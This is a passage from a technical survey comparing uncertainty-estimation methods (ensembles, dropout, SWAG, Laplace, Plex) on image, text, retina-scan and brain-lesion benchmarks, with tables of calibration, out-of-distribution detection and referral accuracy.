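| BatchEnsemble, both phases | 0.940 | 0.927 | 0.827 |
| Deep ensemble, finetuning only | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.831 |
| Deep ensemble, both phases | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Plex | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.831 |

On ImageNet against Places365, the deep ensemble is the best method but barely improves on the plain model, misordering 16.6% of pairs compared with 17.2%. Pretraining the plain model on ImageNet-21K instead of JFT helps more than adding the ensemble. This test supports the view that uncertainty methods have become redundant.

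The methods make more difference when the new classes come from CIFAR-10. Plex misorders 4.6% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for the plain model, and adding only a heteroscedastic layer gives about three-quarters of that improvement. The same layer makes the plain model slightly worse at recognising house numbers as new. The Gaussian process layer, designed for unfamiliar inputs, improves none of the three results when added during finetuning. Its theoretical advantage depends on distances in the representation, and a large pretrained network may already place new images far enough from the known classes for an ordinary layer to give them low confidence.

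The methods rank differently on text tasks. The next table shows how well base-size T5 models detect requests that a digital assistant cannot serve, both standard ones and near ones that resemble known requests.

| Method | Standard requests (AUROC) | Near requests (AUROC) | Near requests (area under precision-recall curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | 0.987 | 0.877 | 0.535 |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.981 | 0.854 | 0.491 |
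| Gaussian process layer | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.554 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 | 0.558 |
| Plex | 0.997 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| Deep ensemble with Gaussian process layers | 0.999 | 0.916 | 0.625 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.616 |

The heteroscedastic layer is very useful on CIFAR-100 but is the worst choice here. Dropout has the best AUROC on near requests, ahead of ensembles that need far more compute, while BatchEnsemble has the best area under the precision-recall curve. The benefits don't simply add up when methods are combined. Adding a Gaussian process layer raises the deep ensemble's score from 0.884 to 0.916, but adding one to BatchEnsemble, which gives Plex, lowers the score from 0.909 to 0.890.

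Even dropout's lead depends on model size, since large Plex has a better combined detection score on near requests than the large model with dropout. Someone who chose a method from the base model's results would have chosen the wrong one for the large model.

### Referring doubtful texts to a person

Tran and colleagues compared eight methods for selective prediction on text, using sentence pairs, assistant requests and toxic comments. A deep ensemble with Gaussian process layers almost always did best on the first two, but it needed about ten times the memory and compute. BatchEnsemble and Plex came next, ahead of the ordinary deep ensemble. On toxic comments, dropout was clearly the best of the methods that needed less memory and compute, whether the test comments came from Wikipedia discussions, like the training data, or from news sites.

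They suggest that the data explain the difference. On a simple, balanced dataset, uncertainty in the output layer may be enough. Only about 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, and the labels are noisy, so it may help to disturb the network's internal representation as well, which dropout does by switching off random units. But BatchEnsemble also changes the internal representation, and dropout still beat it on these comments, so this explanation cannot be complete.

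With small models, Plex was often among the weaker methods, and the plain model was best on assistant requests. With base and large models, Plex generally ranked first, followed by dropout and then the plain model, except on toxic comments.

### Predictions on shifted images

Uncertainty methods can also improve accuracy. Tran and colleagues found that the large BatchEnsemble model had better accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score than the plain large model on shifted versions of ImageNet, including corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. BatchEnsemble made almost no difference on neighbouring video frames, where larger models and JFT pretraining did help.

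Uncertainty methods helped a pretrained model classify unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, but pretraining itself appeared to matter more. Tran and colleagues held whole subgroups of the CIFAR classes out of training and measured accuracy on each. Replacing Plex's heteroscedastic layer with an ordinary one lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the ensemble as well lowered it much more. The gap between the pretrained model with neither method and an earlier model without large-scale pretraining was larger still.

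### Bayesian methods on data from real use

Plex borrows little from Bayesian deep learning apart from its Gaussian process layer. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) makes a much wider comparison. It uses six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the distribution shifts come from real applications. The models identify animals at new camera locations, classify land use in satellite images from later years, identify genetic treatments of cells in new laboratory batches, detect toxic comments, predict the star ratings that new reviewers give, and estimate the wealth of African communities from satellite images. Several scores count only the group on which a model does worst.

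Besides deep ensembles, dropout and SNGP, they tested several ways of approximating the posterior, the distribution over a network's weights:

- SWAG saves the weights at intervals during the last part of training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them.
- The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the last layer's weights could move without fitting the training data much worse.
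- Bayes by Backprop learns an average and a spread for each weight during training. For finetuned models, Seligmann and colleagues applied it to the last layers only.

Each method then draws several sets of weights, ten per prediction on WILDS, and averages the resulting predictions. Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles of most of these models, such as an ensemble of several SWAG models with different starting points.

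They report calibration with a sign, by leaving out the absolute value in the ECE:

signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (accuracy_b − confidence_b)

A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. Without the absolute value, the bins no longer matter, and the sum is overall accuracy minus average confidence. It can be zero for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others. Seligmann and colleagues found such cancellation rare in practice, because most of their models erred in one direction almost everywhere.

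#### Newly trained networks

Seligmann and colleagues trained their networks for the wealth task and for CIFAR-10 without pretraining. The CIFAR-10 results show why the sign is useful:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Signed ECE, clean images | Accuracy, heavy corruption | Signed ECE, heavy corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.5% | −0.045 | 68.9% | −0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | +0.007 | 62.9% | −0.141 |
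| SWAG | 92.1% | +0.042 | 69.6% | −0.012 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | +0.003 | 73.3% | −0.075 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0% | +0.099 | 72.8% | +0.082 |

On clean images, dropout and the deep ensemble look almost perfectly calibrated, while SWAG is about as badly calibrated as the plain network. On heavily corrupted images, SWAG is the best calibrated of the five, though a developer who looked only at clean images would have rejected it. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so every model moves towards overconfidence. SWAG starts out underconfident, so this shift brings its confidence close to its accuracy. Its confidence also tracks the loss of accuracy better than dropout's does.

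All the methods were overconfident on the wealth task. The models predict a range for this task, and a 90% range should contain the true value 90% of the time. Averaged over ten confidence levels, the plain network's ranges contained the true value 38 percentage points less often than they should have. A deep ensemble reduced this gap to 28 points, and rank-1 variational inference, a Bayesian relative of BatchEnsemble, reduced it to 21. The deep ensemble raised the correlation between predicted and actual wealth only from 0.487 to 0.520, well within the margin of error.

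Seligmann and colleagues also checked whether methods that come closer to the true posterior are more reliable. For CIFAR-10, they could compare predictions with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that in principle approximates the posterior accurately but is far too slow for normal use. The SWAG ensemble's predictions were closer to this reference than the deep ensemble's. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was only 90.3% accurate on clean images and 59.2% on heavily corrupted ones, worse than the plain network, so matching it more closely did not guarantee better predictions. The comparison is not decisive, because other researchers have questioned whether its samples represent the posterior well.

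#### Finetuned networks

The other five WILDS tasks used pretrained networks, and the results depended heavily on the type of network. On the three image tasks, which used convolutional networks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated on shifted data, even though all members started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their last layers. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout models improved only slightly on a standard deep ensemble. On the animal photographs, a single SWAG or dropout model predicted about as well as a deep ensemble.

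Ensembles barely improved accuracy or calibration with DistilBERT, a compact language model and the only one Seligmann and colleagues tested. The researchers suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that finetuning led them all to the same solution. They ruled out the length of training as the main cause because the comments model trained for 84,000 updates, close to the animal model's 97,000. But the members of the image ensembles also started close together, so something specific to the language model or its tasks must have contributed to the failure if the shared start was a cause.

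Pretraining did not solve calibration. On the group of comments where the plain language model did worst, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points. Bayes by Backprop gave the best accuracy on both text tasks but did not improve calibration, and it made the review-rating model more overconfident. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks, which helped on toxic comments, where the other models were overconfident, but made it underconfident on reviews.

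Seligmann and colleagues found that dropout was the least accurate method on toxic comments, and no dropout rate they tried made it better than the plain model. Tran and colleagues found it the best of the methods with modest compute requirements for the same kind of task. The two results need not conflict. Tran and colleagues used the larger T5 models, trained them on Wikipedia comments and scored how well the model and a reviewer performed together, whereas Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-scoring demographic group. Dropout may rank doubtful comments well without improving accuracy for that group. Either way, neither result establishes how well dropout works on toxic comments in general.

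The Laplace approximation was similarly inconsistent. It gave the best calibration of any single model on animal photographs but was much less accurate than the others on land use and cells. Drawing more samples improved its accuracy only slightly. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues recommended applying it to the last layer as the best trade-off between performance and calibration. Seligmann and colleagues used different trained networks and averaged the predictions differently, so their results neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones.

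The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Compared with ordinary finetuning, dropout and Laplace added almost no training time, SWAG added up to 50%, and Bayes by Backprop on the last layers added 60% to 270%. An ensemble of five takes five times as long to train. Dropout and SWAG need several passes for every prediction, so they are slow to run even though they are relatively fast to train.

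### Twenty-three methods on one image network

*probly* (2026), a newer benchmark, keeps the network fixed and varies the uncertainty method. For its ImageNet tests, it takes a ResNet-50 with pretrained ImageNet weights, trains it further on ImageNet, and compares the result with 23 alternative methods. The first column below gives the accuracy-rejection area, which is a model's accuracy on the answers it keeps, averaged over all possible shares of withheld answers. The other columns give AUROCs for detecting new classes that are either similar to ImageNet's or very different.

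| Method | Accuracy-rejection area | Similar new classes | Very different new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper, same ten networks | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
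| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |

Only six of the 23 methods have a higher area than the single network at selective prediction, which means withholding doubtful answers, and 15 have a lower one. The best method, the deep ensemble, improves the area by 0.008 but takes roughly eight times as long to train. The ensemble also detects very different inputs better, misordering 18.0% of pairs compared with 22.1% for the single network. The Laplace approximation matches the ensemble at this detection task but is worse than the single network at selective prediction, so a benchmark with only one of these tasks would have rated it well or poorly depending on which task it included.

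Efficient methods do less well here than in earlier results. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that SNGP beat other single-network methods, but here it does worse than the unmodified network in all three columns and on CIFAR-10, where the networks had no pretraining. BatchEnsemble roughly equals the single network on CIFAR-10 but does worse on ImageNet, where it receives its rescaling vectors only after the shared weights have been trained. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' advice to use BatchEnsemble from pretraining onwards. The benchmark generally takes each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, so more careful tuning might improve some methods' results.

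The benchmark is weak evidence about models like Plex. A ResNet-50 is a much older design than a large vision transformer, and it was pretrained only on the ImageNet photographs it later had to classify. Because it had not seen billions of other images, it may have left more for an ensemble to correct. The ensembles were also limited, because all ten members started from the same weights and differed only through the randomness of training.

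### The same ensemble with a different score

The credal wrapper in the table requires no training beyond that of the deep ensemble. It records the lowest and highest probability that any of the ensemble's ten networks gives to each class. These limits define a set of possible predictive distributions, called a credal set. The wrapper measures knowledge uncertainty as the difference in entropy between the most and least spread-out distributions in the set. The usual calculation for a deep ensemble averages how far each network's prediction is from the mean prediction, so one network that differs from the rest has less influence than in the credal wrapper.

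This change alone raises the AUROC on similar new classes from 0.783 to 0.800. That gain is almost three times as large as the ensemble's gain over the single network, but the change also slightly lowers the accuracy-rejection area. The results of comparing methods therefore also depend on the formulas that turn their outputs into one number.

*probly* tests this by replacing the entropy formula with two others. One measures total uncertainty as one minus the largest average probability. Its measure of knowledge uncertainty is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however different their probabilities. For ImageNet models tested on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, using this measure instead of entropy lowers the deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.753. BatchEnsemble's falls from 0.771 to 0.536, barely above chance, because its members almost always agree on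 the class.

The uncertainty formula usually matters little for selective prediction, but there are exceptions. One is an ensemble whose members share every layer except the last. On ImageNet, its area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.098 with entropy, much worse than the single network's 0.073, but 0.075 with the other formula. Most of its apparent failure therefore came from how the benchmark scored its uncertainty. Tran and colleagues avoid such choices in most tests by using the largest class probability for every method. This makes the comparison fairer but ignores any information in the disagreement between ensemble members.

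### Which examples to label next

Knowledge uncertainty should be particularly useful for active learning, because more data can reduce it. *probly* finds little support for this in tests on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10, all with newly trained networks. It scores each method by average test accuracy across all labelling rounds.

On a synthetic table with five classes, a plain network scored 0.890 when it selected examples by the margin between its top two classes, and 0.875 when it selected them at random. A deep ensemble scored 0.857 when it selected by total uncertainty and 0.783 by knowledge uncertainty, both worse than one network with random selection. On a table of handwritten letters, the differences were smaller, and dropout scored 0.963 against 0.959 for the plain network with margin selection. The paper suggests that labels are most random near the boundary between two classes,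 where a new label is most informative. Selecting by a measure that excludes this randomness would then miss some of the most useful examples.

The deep ensemble won on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.843 against 0.815 for the plain network with margin selection. When the images to label were chosen at random, the ensemble scored 0.815 and the plain network 0.794. About half of the improvement from 0.794 to 0.843 therefore came from the ensemble being a better classifier, not from choosing better examples.

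In *probly*, margin selection helped even without pretraining, whereas Tran and colleagues found no such benefit. This is probably because the networks in *probly* started with 1,000 labelled images and theirs started with only 20.

### Disagreement among people

The heteroscedastic layer was designed for label uncertainty, and in 2022 Tran and colleagues found that models with this layer matched raters' votes better than the plain model. On ImageNet ReaL-H, Plex had the lowest KL divergence of all the models except the deep ensemble, which needs more compute. Plex lost this advantage on CIFAR-10H. The layer learns which classes people confuse, and CIFAR-10H's ten classes have far fewer confusable pairs than ImageNet's thousand. Plex also classifies over 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a small number of ambiguous images may determine the result.

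The deep ensemble's success is more surprising, because disagreement between networks is supposed to reflect missing knowledge, not ambiguous labels. But averaging networks that disagree spreads the probability over several classes, which lowers the divergence wherever people also disagree. Because the score compares only the final probabilities, it does not distinguish a model that has learned which dogs people confuse from one that is unsure about those dogs.

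A stricter test is whether the human votes lie within the range of an ensemble's predictions. *probly* trained ensembles of ten pretrained ResNet-50 networks on several datasets with many ratings per image. For each test image, it checked whether some weighted average of the ten predictions matched the distribution of the raters' votes. Such an average existed for only 3% of microscope images of mouse bone and 27% of MRI scans rated for quality. The networks often gave similar probabilities that did not match the experts' votes.

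An ensemble method that deliberately trains more varied members covered the votes on 83% of the MRI scans, but its ranges were so wide that they excluded little. The gap between the lowest and highest probability for a class averaged 67 percentage points, compared with 13 for the ordinary ensemble. The same method covered the votes on only 3.5% of the mouse bone images. The MRI percentages are rough because the dataset has 310 images, with only a fifth of them in the test set.

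Multiple ratings also reveal a problem with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Users choose how often the set should contain the correct answer, for example 90% of the time, and the method sets its threshold on held-out data to achieve this on average. On the mouse bone images, one common version reached exactly 90%. But when *probly* compared each set with the experts' votes, only 74% of the sets contained classes that together had at least 90% of the votes. The method still reached 90% overall because sets that were too large for easy images offset sets that were too small for ambiguous ones.

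## What do retina scans and other medical images show about pretrained models?

Pretraining might contribute little to diagnosing retina scans, because they look so unlike web photographs. In 2022, a large pretrained model was indeed less accurate on American scans than much smaller networks that were not trained on web photographs. On Indian scans, its probabilities remained far more reliable than those of the model that did best on the American scans, but some of the older networks still did better when a doctor handled the doubtful cases.

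### Small networks in 2019

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* trained convolutional networks of about 2.5 million parameters from random starting weights. For the referral test, it ranked scans by the entropy of the model's averaged prediction and referred those with predictions closest to 50/50 to an imagined doctor. A control model referred scans at random.

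Without referral, every method was between 84.2% and 85.3% accurate on American scans, only a few points above the 81% that a program gets by calling every patient healthy. Because these accuracies were so close, differences after referral came almost entirely from how well the methods ranked the scans. When the doctor took half of the scans, accuracy on the rest was 84.8% with random referral, 86.1% with the plain network, 89.9% with a deep ensemble and 91.3% with Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble of dropout networks did best, at 92.4%. Monte Carlo dropout used the same trained weights as the plain network but averaged 100 random passes, and this change alone raised accuracy by five percentage points.

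Mean-field variational inference, the approach behind Bayes by Backprop, did worse than dropout, reaching only 88.1%. In an earlier comparison on the UCI datasets, mean-field inference had done better, with an average rank of 7.5 to dropout's 12.1.

In 2019, referral also raised the accuracy of the ensemble of dropout networks on the Indian scans, from 79.4% on all the scans to 87.1% on the half it did not refer.

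### Larger networks, different winners

For RETINA, Band and colleagues switched to ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters. They tested six methods, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three, and tried at least 32 settings for each method. The additions included rank-1 variational inference, the Bayesian counterpart of BatchEnsemble, and function-space variational inference, which places prior assumptions on the network's outputs instead of its weights. The table gives each model's accuracy on the scans it kept.

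| Method | US, no referral | US, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Ensemble, function-space method | 90.6% | 97.1% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
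| Ensemble, mean-field method | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble, rank-1 method | 89.3% | 96.9% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |

On American scans, the dropout ensemble performed best at every referral rate. When it referred half of the scans to a doctor, that half contained about 87% of its mistakes. On Indian scans, the referred half contained about 52% of its mistakes, barely more than a random half would. The mean-field ensemble was one of the weakest on American scans, but on Indian scans its referred half contained about 76% of its mistakes.

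With half of the Indian scans referred, the larger network's dropout ensemble was 88.0% accurate, surprisingly little better than the 87.1% for the small networks of 2019. It was a much better classifier before referral, but its uncertainty estimates no longer identified its errors. The two projects also prepared the images differently, so network size may not be the only cause.

This problem did not show up in the usual measure of diagnostic quality, ordinary AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. AUROC was higher on Indian scans than on American ones for every method, rising from 87.4% to 92.2% for the plain network. Britain's National Health Service asks automated systems to flag at least 85% of sick patients and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout models met this standard on American scans, while nearly every method met it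 on Indian ones. Band and colleagues found that the different proportion of sick patients did not explain the improvement. They suspect other factors, such as the cameras or the patients' demographics.

Most clinics would set a fixed cut-off for uncertainty. If they chose it on American scans, it would probably send a smaller share of Indian patients to the doctor, even though the models make more mistakes on their scans. The plain network's uncertainty was higher for a random Indian scan than for a random American one only 38% of the time, and the highest figure for any method was 52%. These figures would be well above 50% if the models' uncertainty reflected how unusual the Indian scans were.

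A small number of local scans can help even if the model isn't trained on them. Band and colleagues used 733 labelled Indian scans, along with American ones, to choose each method's settings. Accuracy on the Indian test scans rose, and it also increased faster as the first half of the cases were referred to a doctor.

### Disease worse than any in training

The ranking changed again on the test of severe disease. Every patient in this test needs a specialist, so accuracy is the share of patients the model correctly identifies as needing one. The dropout ensemble identified 87.4% and a single dropout network 86.4%. The plain network and the deep ensemble each identified about 74%, and the function-space method, which did very well on the data from India, identified 68.6%.

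Here referral worked as intended, and accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred to the doctor. Once Monte Carlo dropout had referred about half the scans, it made no mistakes on the rest. The plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve the same result. Some models, including the plain network, were confident about many of the patients they missed, which is dangerous because no doctor would see those scans.

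Band and colleagues also treated severe disease as something to detect, measuring how often a model was more uncertain about a severe scan than a familiar one. An ensemble trained with a radial variant of mean-field inference did best by a clear margin, with an AUROC of 79.7%, but it caught only 54.4% of severely ill patients. The dropout ensemble had an AUROC of 38.3% because it was confident about most severe scans, and usually right. Choosing a model by the detection test alone would therefore favor one that sends almost half of severely ill patients home unless a doctor intervenes.

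### What pretraining added

In 2022, Tran and colleagues finetuned their large image models on the same American scans. The models have several times as many parameters as an ensemble of three ResNet-50s. In the table, log-loss means negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. The first two rows show results for ResNet-50s that Band and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Model | US accuracy | India accuracy | US log-loss | India log-loss |
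|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble, function-space method | 90.6% | 88.9% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Plain pretrained model (ImageNet-21K) | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Plain pretrained model (JFT) | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Plex (ImageNet-21K) | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Plex (JFT) | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

On American scans, the dropout ensemble does better than all four pretrained models on both measures. Tran and colleagues suspect that the pretrained weights help little because retina scans are so different from the pretraining images. On Indian scans, both versions of Plex do better than the ensemble. From American to Indian scans, accuracy falls by only 1.2 points for Plex with JFT pretraining, compared with 4.0 points for the ensemble.

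The plain JFT model is harder to judge because, on Indian scans, it is 2.1 points less accurate than the dropout ensemble but has about half the log-loss. This is possible because log-loss depends heavily on confident mistakes. The ensemble gets 12.4% of the scans wrong. If those mistakes accounted for its entire log-loss, the average penalty per mistake would be 7.4, the penalty for being 99.9% confident in a wrong answer. The plain model gets 14.5% wrong, and the same calculation gives a penalty of 3.4, or about 97% confidence. These are upper limits, since right answers also contribute a little, but the ensemble clearly makes fewer and much more confident mistakes.

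This effect is so extreme that an inaccurate classifier can have the better log-loss. In the main comparison, the radial ensemble was only 69.0% accurate on Indian scans, but its log-loss was 0.65, well below the dropout ensemble's.

Tran and colleagues wrote that pretraining on either dataset improved every measure on the Indian scans compared with the best ResNet-50. Their figures support this for Plex, which adds uncertainty methods, but not for pretraining alone. The plain JFT model is less accurate than the single dropout ResNet-50, at 86.8%, and the plain ImageNet-21K model is less accurate than the ensemble. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained models are transformers and the older ones are convolutional networks. Separating the two effects would require training a large transformer from scratch on the retina scans.

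Even Plex's lead depends on which model it is compared with. Tran and colleagues compared it with the dropout ensemble, the best of the older models on American scans. That is a sensible choice if a developer must pick a model without Indian data. But on Indian scans, the function-space ensemble matched Plex's accuracy of 88.9%, and the ordinary deep ensemble had an area under the precision-recall curve of 91.1%, slightly above the 90.8% for Plex with ImageNet-21K pretraining. Plex has a clear advantage over all of these ensembles only in log-loss.

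### Which scans should the doctor see?

With two classes, temperature scaling can improve a model's log-loss without changing the order in which patients are referred, so a better log-loss does not mean better referrals. The next table therefore compares areas under the accuracy-rejection curve. All the pretrained models in it used ImageNet-21K, and the last five rows are ResNet-50s trained from scratch.

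| Model | US scans | Indian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Pretrained, Gaussian process layer | 95.1% | 89.4% |
| Pretrained, heteroscedastic layer | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Plex | 96.3% | 90.4% |
| Plain network | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Ensemble, mean-field method | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble, rank-1 method | 96.2% | 92.8% |

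Pretraining improved a plain network by 2.2 points on Indian scans. But two ensembles trained from scratch did better than every pretrained model, even though Plex was about as accurate as the ensembles before referral. A heteroscedastic layer on its own also beat the full Plex model, 91.2% to 90.4%. This layer models unreliable labels, which may partly explain its advantage, since some of the retina labels are wrong. But the American labels contain errors too, and the layer made almost no difference there. The 0.8-point gap is also small, given that the standard error on Indian scans was between 0.4 and 0.8 for several of the older methods.

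Tran and colleagues found that none of their models became steadily more accurate on the Indian scans as the referral rate increased. Past a certain point, the models assigned too much uncertainty to correct answers and too little to mistakes. This pattern did not appear on American scans or on severe disease.

The plain ResNet-50 has the same problem, as its accuracies at three referral rates show. It misdiagnoses about 404 of the 2,929 Indian patients. After a doctor reads the half of the scans it is least certain about, about 182 mistakes remain in the other half. If the doctor then reads the next least certain fifth of all the scans, about 586, he or she finds about 53 more mistakes, an error rate of 9%. Choosing those 586 at random from the remaining half would have uncovered about 73. The network misdiagnoses 15% of the final 30% of scans, even though it is most certain about them.

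Having a doctor read more scans still protects some patients, because the doctor corrects any errors in them. But the model doesn't necessarily become more accurate on the remaining scans as the doctor takes more cases. A clinic that chose its referral rate from the American curve would expect the dropout ensemble to be 97.8% accurate on the half of the scans it keeps, but the actual accuracy would be 88.0%. To find this out in advance, the clinic would have to label a sample of its own scans, plot accuracy against referral rate, and see where the curve stops rising.

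The pretrained models did much better on severe disease. Plex and the heteroscedastic layer both reached an area under the curve of 96.9%, compared with 94.4% for the plain pretrained model and 90.4% for the plain ResNet-50. On the milder American cases in the same experiment, however, Plex was the worst of the four pretrained models, with 95.4% against 96.3% for the plain pretrained model. Pretraining therefore appears to help more with a shift to severe disease than with a change of patients and cameras, although a clinic abroad may face both at once.

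### Brain lesions in a new hospital

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a task in which a model must outline lesions caused by multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, on three-dimensional brain scans. The model classifies every voxel, a cube one millimetre wide, as lesion or healthy tissue, whereas a retina model gives one answer per patient. Doctors draw these outlines by hand to follow the disease, which is slow, and they don't always agree on them.

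Hospitals rarely share such scans, so the training set has only 33, from three French cities and one Dutch town. Another 33 scans from the same places test the model under familiar conditions. Malinin and colleagues use 25 scans from Ljubljana, Slovenia, for development and 74 from Lausanne, Switzerland, for the shifted test. Privacy rules prevent them from releasing the Lausanne scans, but other researchers can submit a model to be scored on them. The hospitals use different scanners, magnetic field strengths and resolutions. They also mark lesions differently. Seven experts worked on each French scan and two on each Lausanne scan, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy in Lausanne may come from the labels.

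The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the volume that both the model and the experts marked, divided by the sum of the volumes each marked. It tends to be higher for patients with more lesions, so the benchmark uses a version that corrects for this. The benchmark also reports R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, treating each voxel as a separate prediction. A lower R-AUC is better.

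Malinin and colleagues compared a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for outlining objects, with UNETR, which replaces part of the U-Net with a transformer. They also trained a U-Net with dropout. Each ensemble consists of five networks, except the dropout ensemble, which is one network run five times. In the table, "familiar" means the French and Dutch test scans.

| Model | Dice, familiar | Dice, Lausanne | R-AUC, familiar | R-AUC, Lausanne |
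|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single U-Net | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77% | 9.87% |
| Single U-Net trained with dropout | 63.9% | 54.4% | 2.66% | 9.71% |
| Single UNETR | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95% | 6.47% |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76% | 7.40% |
| Dropout ensemble | 61.8% | 50.1% | 2.52% | 7.89% |
| UNETR ensemble | 71.4% | 59.5% | 0.63% | 2.88% |

Nearly every model loses about 12 points of overlap when the hospital changes. UNETR starts higher but falls just as far, so it is no more resistant to the shift. Its advantage is larger in uncertainty. In Lausanne, the UNETR ensemble has less than half the R-AUC of the U-Net ensemble, although its outlines are only two points better.

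The dropout ensemble has the worst outlines of all six, yet its R-AUC in Lausanne is lower than that of a single U-Net whose outlines are almost six points better. A model with worse outlines can still be more useful if it shows an expert where to look. But the single networks rank voxels by entropy, while the ensembles rank them by how much their members disagree, so some of the ensembles' advantage may come from the choice of measure, as it did for the credal wrapper on ImageNet.

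None of these baselines is a large pretrained model, so the test doesn't show whether pretraining would reduce the loss in Lausanne. Malinin and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the best way to show doctors uncertainty about millions of voxels without distracting them. The R-AUC assumes that the expert corrects individual voxels in order of uncertainty, which no doctor would do.

### Models pretrained on medical images

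If retina scans are too different from web photographs, an obvious remedy is to pretrain on medical images. Researchers call large models trained this way medical foundation models. One example, RETFound, was pretrained on retinal images and is a common starting point for work on the eye.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of estimating uncertainty on three versions of a vision transformer, across several retinal diseases. No model or method was best everywhere, and a method that helped with one disease or network could make results worse with another. Foundation models built for the eye were not consistently more reliable. Methods that needed more computation often failed to beat the model's ordinary confidence, and better diagnosis did not always come with better calibration or better referral. Rankings in the RETINA benchmark were just as unstable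 in 2022, so newer and more specialised pretraining has not removed the need to test each property separately.

Jebeli and colleagues had more success with conformal prediction, whose coverage came close to the chosen level in varied settings. But the guarantee holds only if the scans used to set the threshold resemble those the model will be given in the clinic, so a threshold set on American scans would carry no guarantee in India.

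*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) applied two common methods for improving calibration, temperature scaling and label smoothing (training a model on slightly softened labels), and neither changed accuracy much. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because it never changes which class has the highest probability. In several of the paper's results, RETFound is about 85% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, is only about 57%, because it does far better on common classes than on rare ones.

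*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) keeps RETFound's weights fixed and changes only the last layer, then checks whether its findings hold on a second dataset. Before attributing any improvement to a Bayesian layer, it also varies the probability of disease at which patients are referred, a control that RETINA's main results lack. A Bayesian layer may miss fewer sick patients simply because it gives everyone a higher probability of disease. An ordinary model can also miss fewer if the clinic refers patients at a probability of 30% instead of 50%, but more healthy people are then referred.

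The same objection applies to RETINA's test on severe disease. The test contains no healthy patients, so a model that leans towards "refer" gains accuracy without making any false referrals. This probably doesn't explain the dropout ensemble's lead, because the ensemble was also the most accurate model on the milder cases, where most patients are healthy. If a model does well only on the severe scans, a lower threshold for referral would be the first explanation to rule out.

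## What do weather, translation, shipping and driving data show that image tests miss?

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and image tests usually divide their data in advance into familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Many other tasks, such as temperature forecasting, lack these clear divisions. A forecast can be off by half a degree or by ten, and one for an unfamiliar place may be excellent. Malinin and colleagues designed the Shifts dataset in 2021 for such tasks. They want a model's uncertainty to rise with both the likelihood and the size of its errors. Flagging every record from a new climate doesn't achieve this, because a model can also fail in familiar climates.

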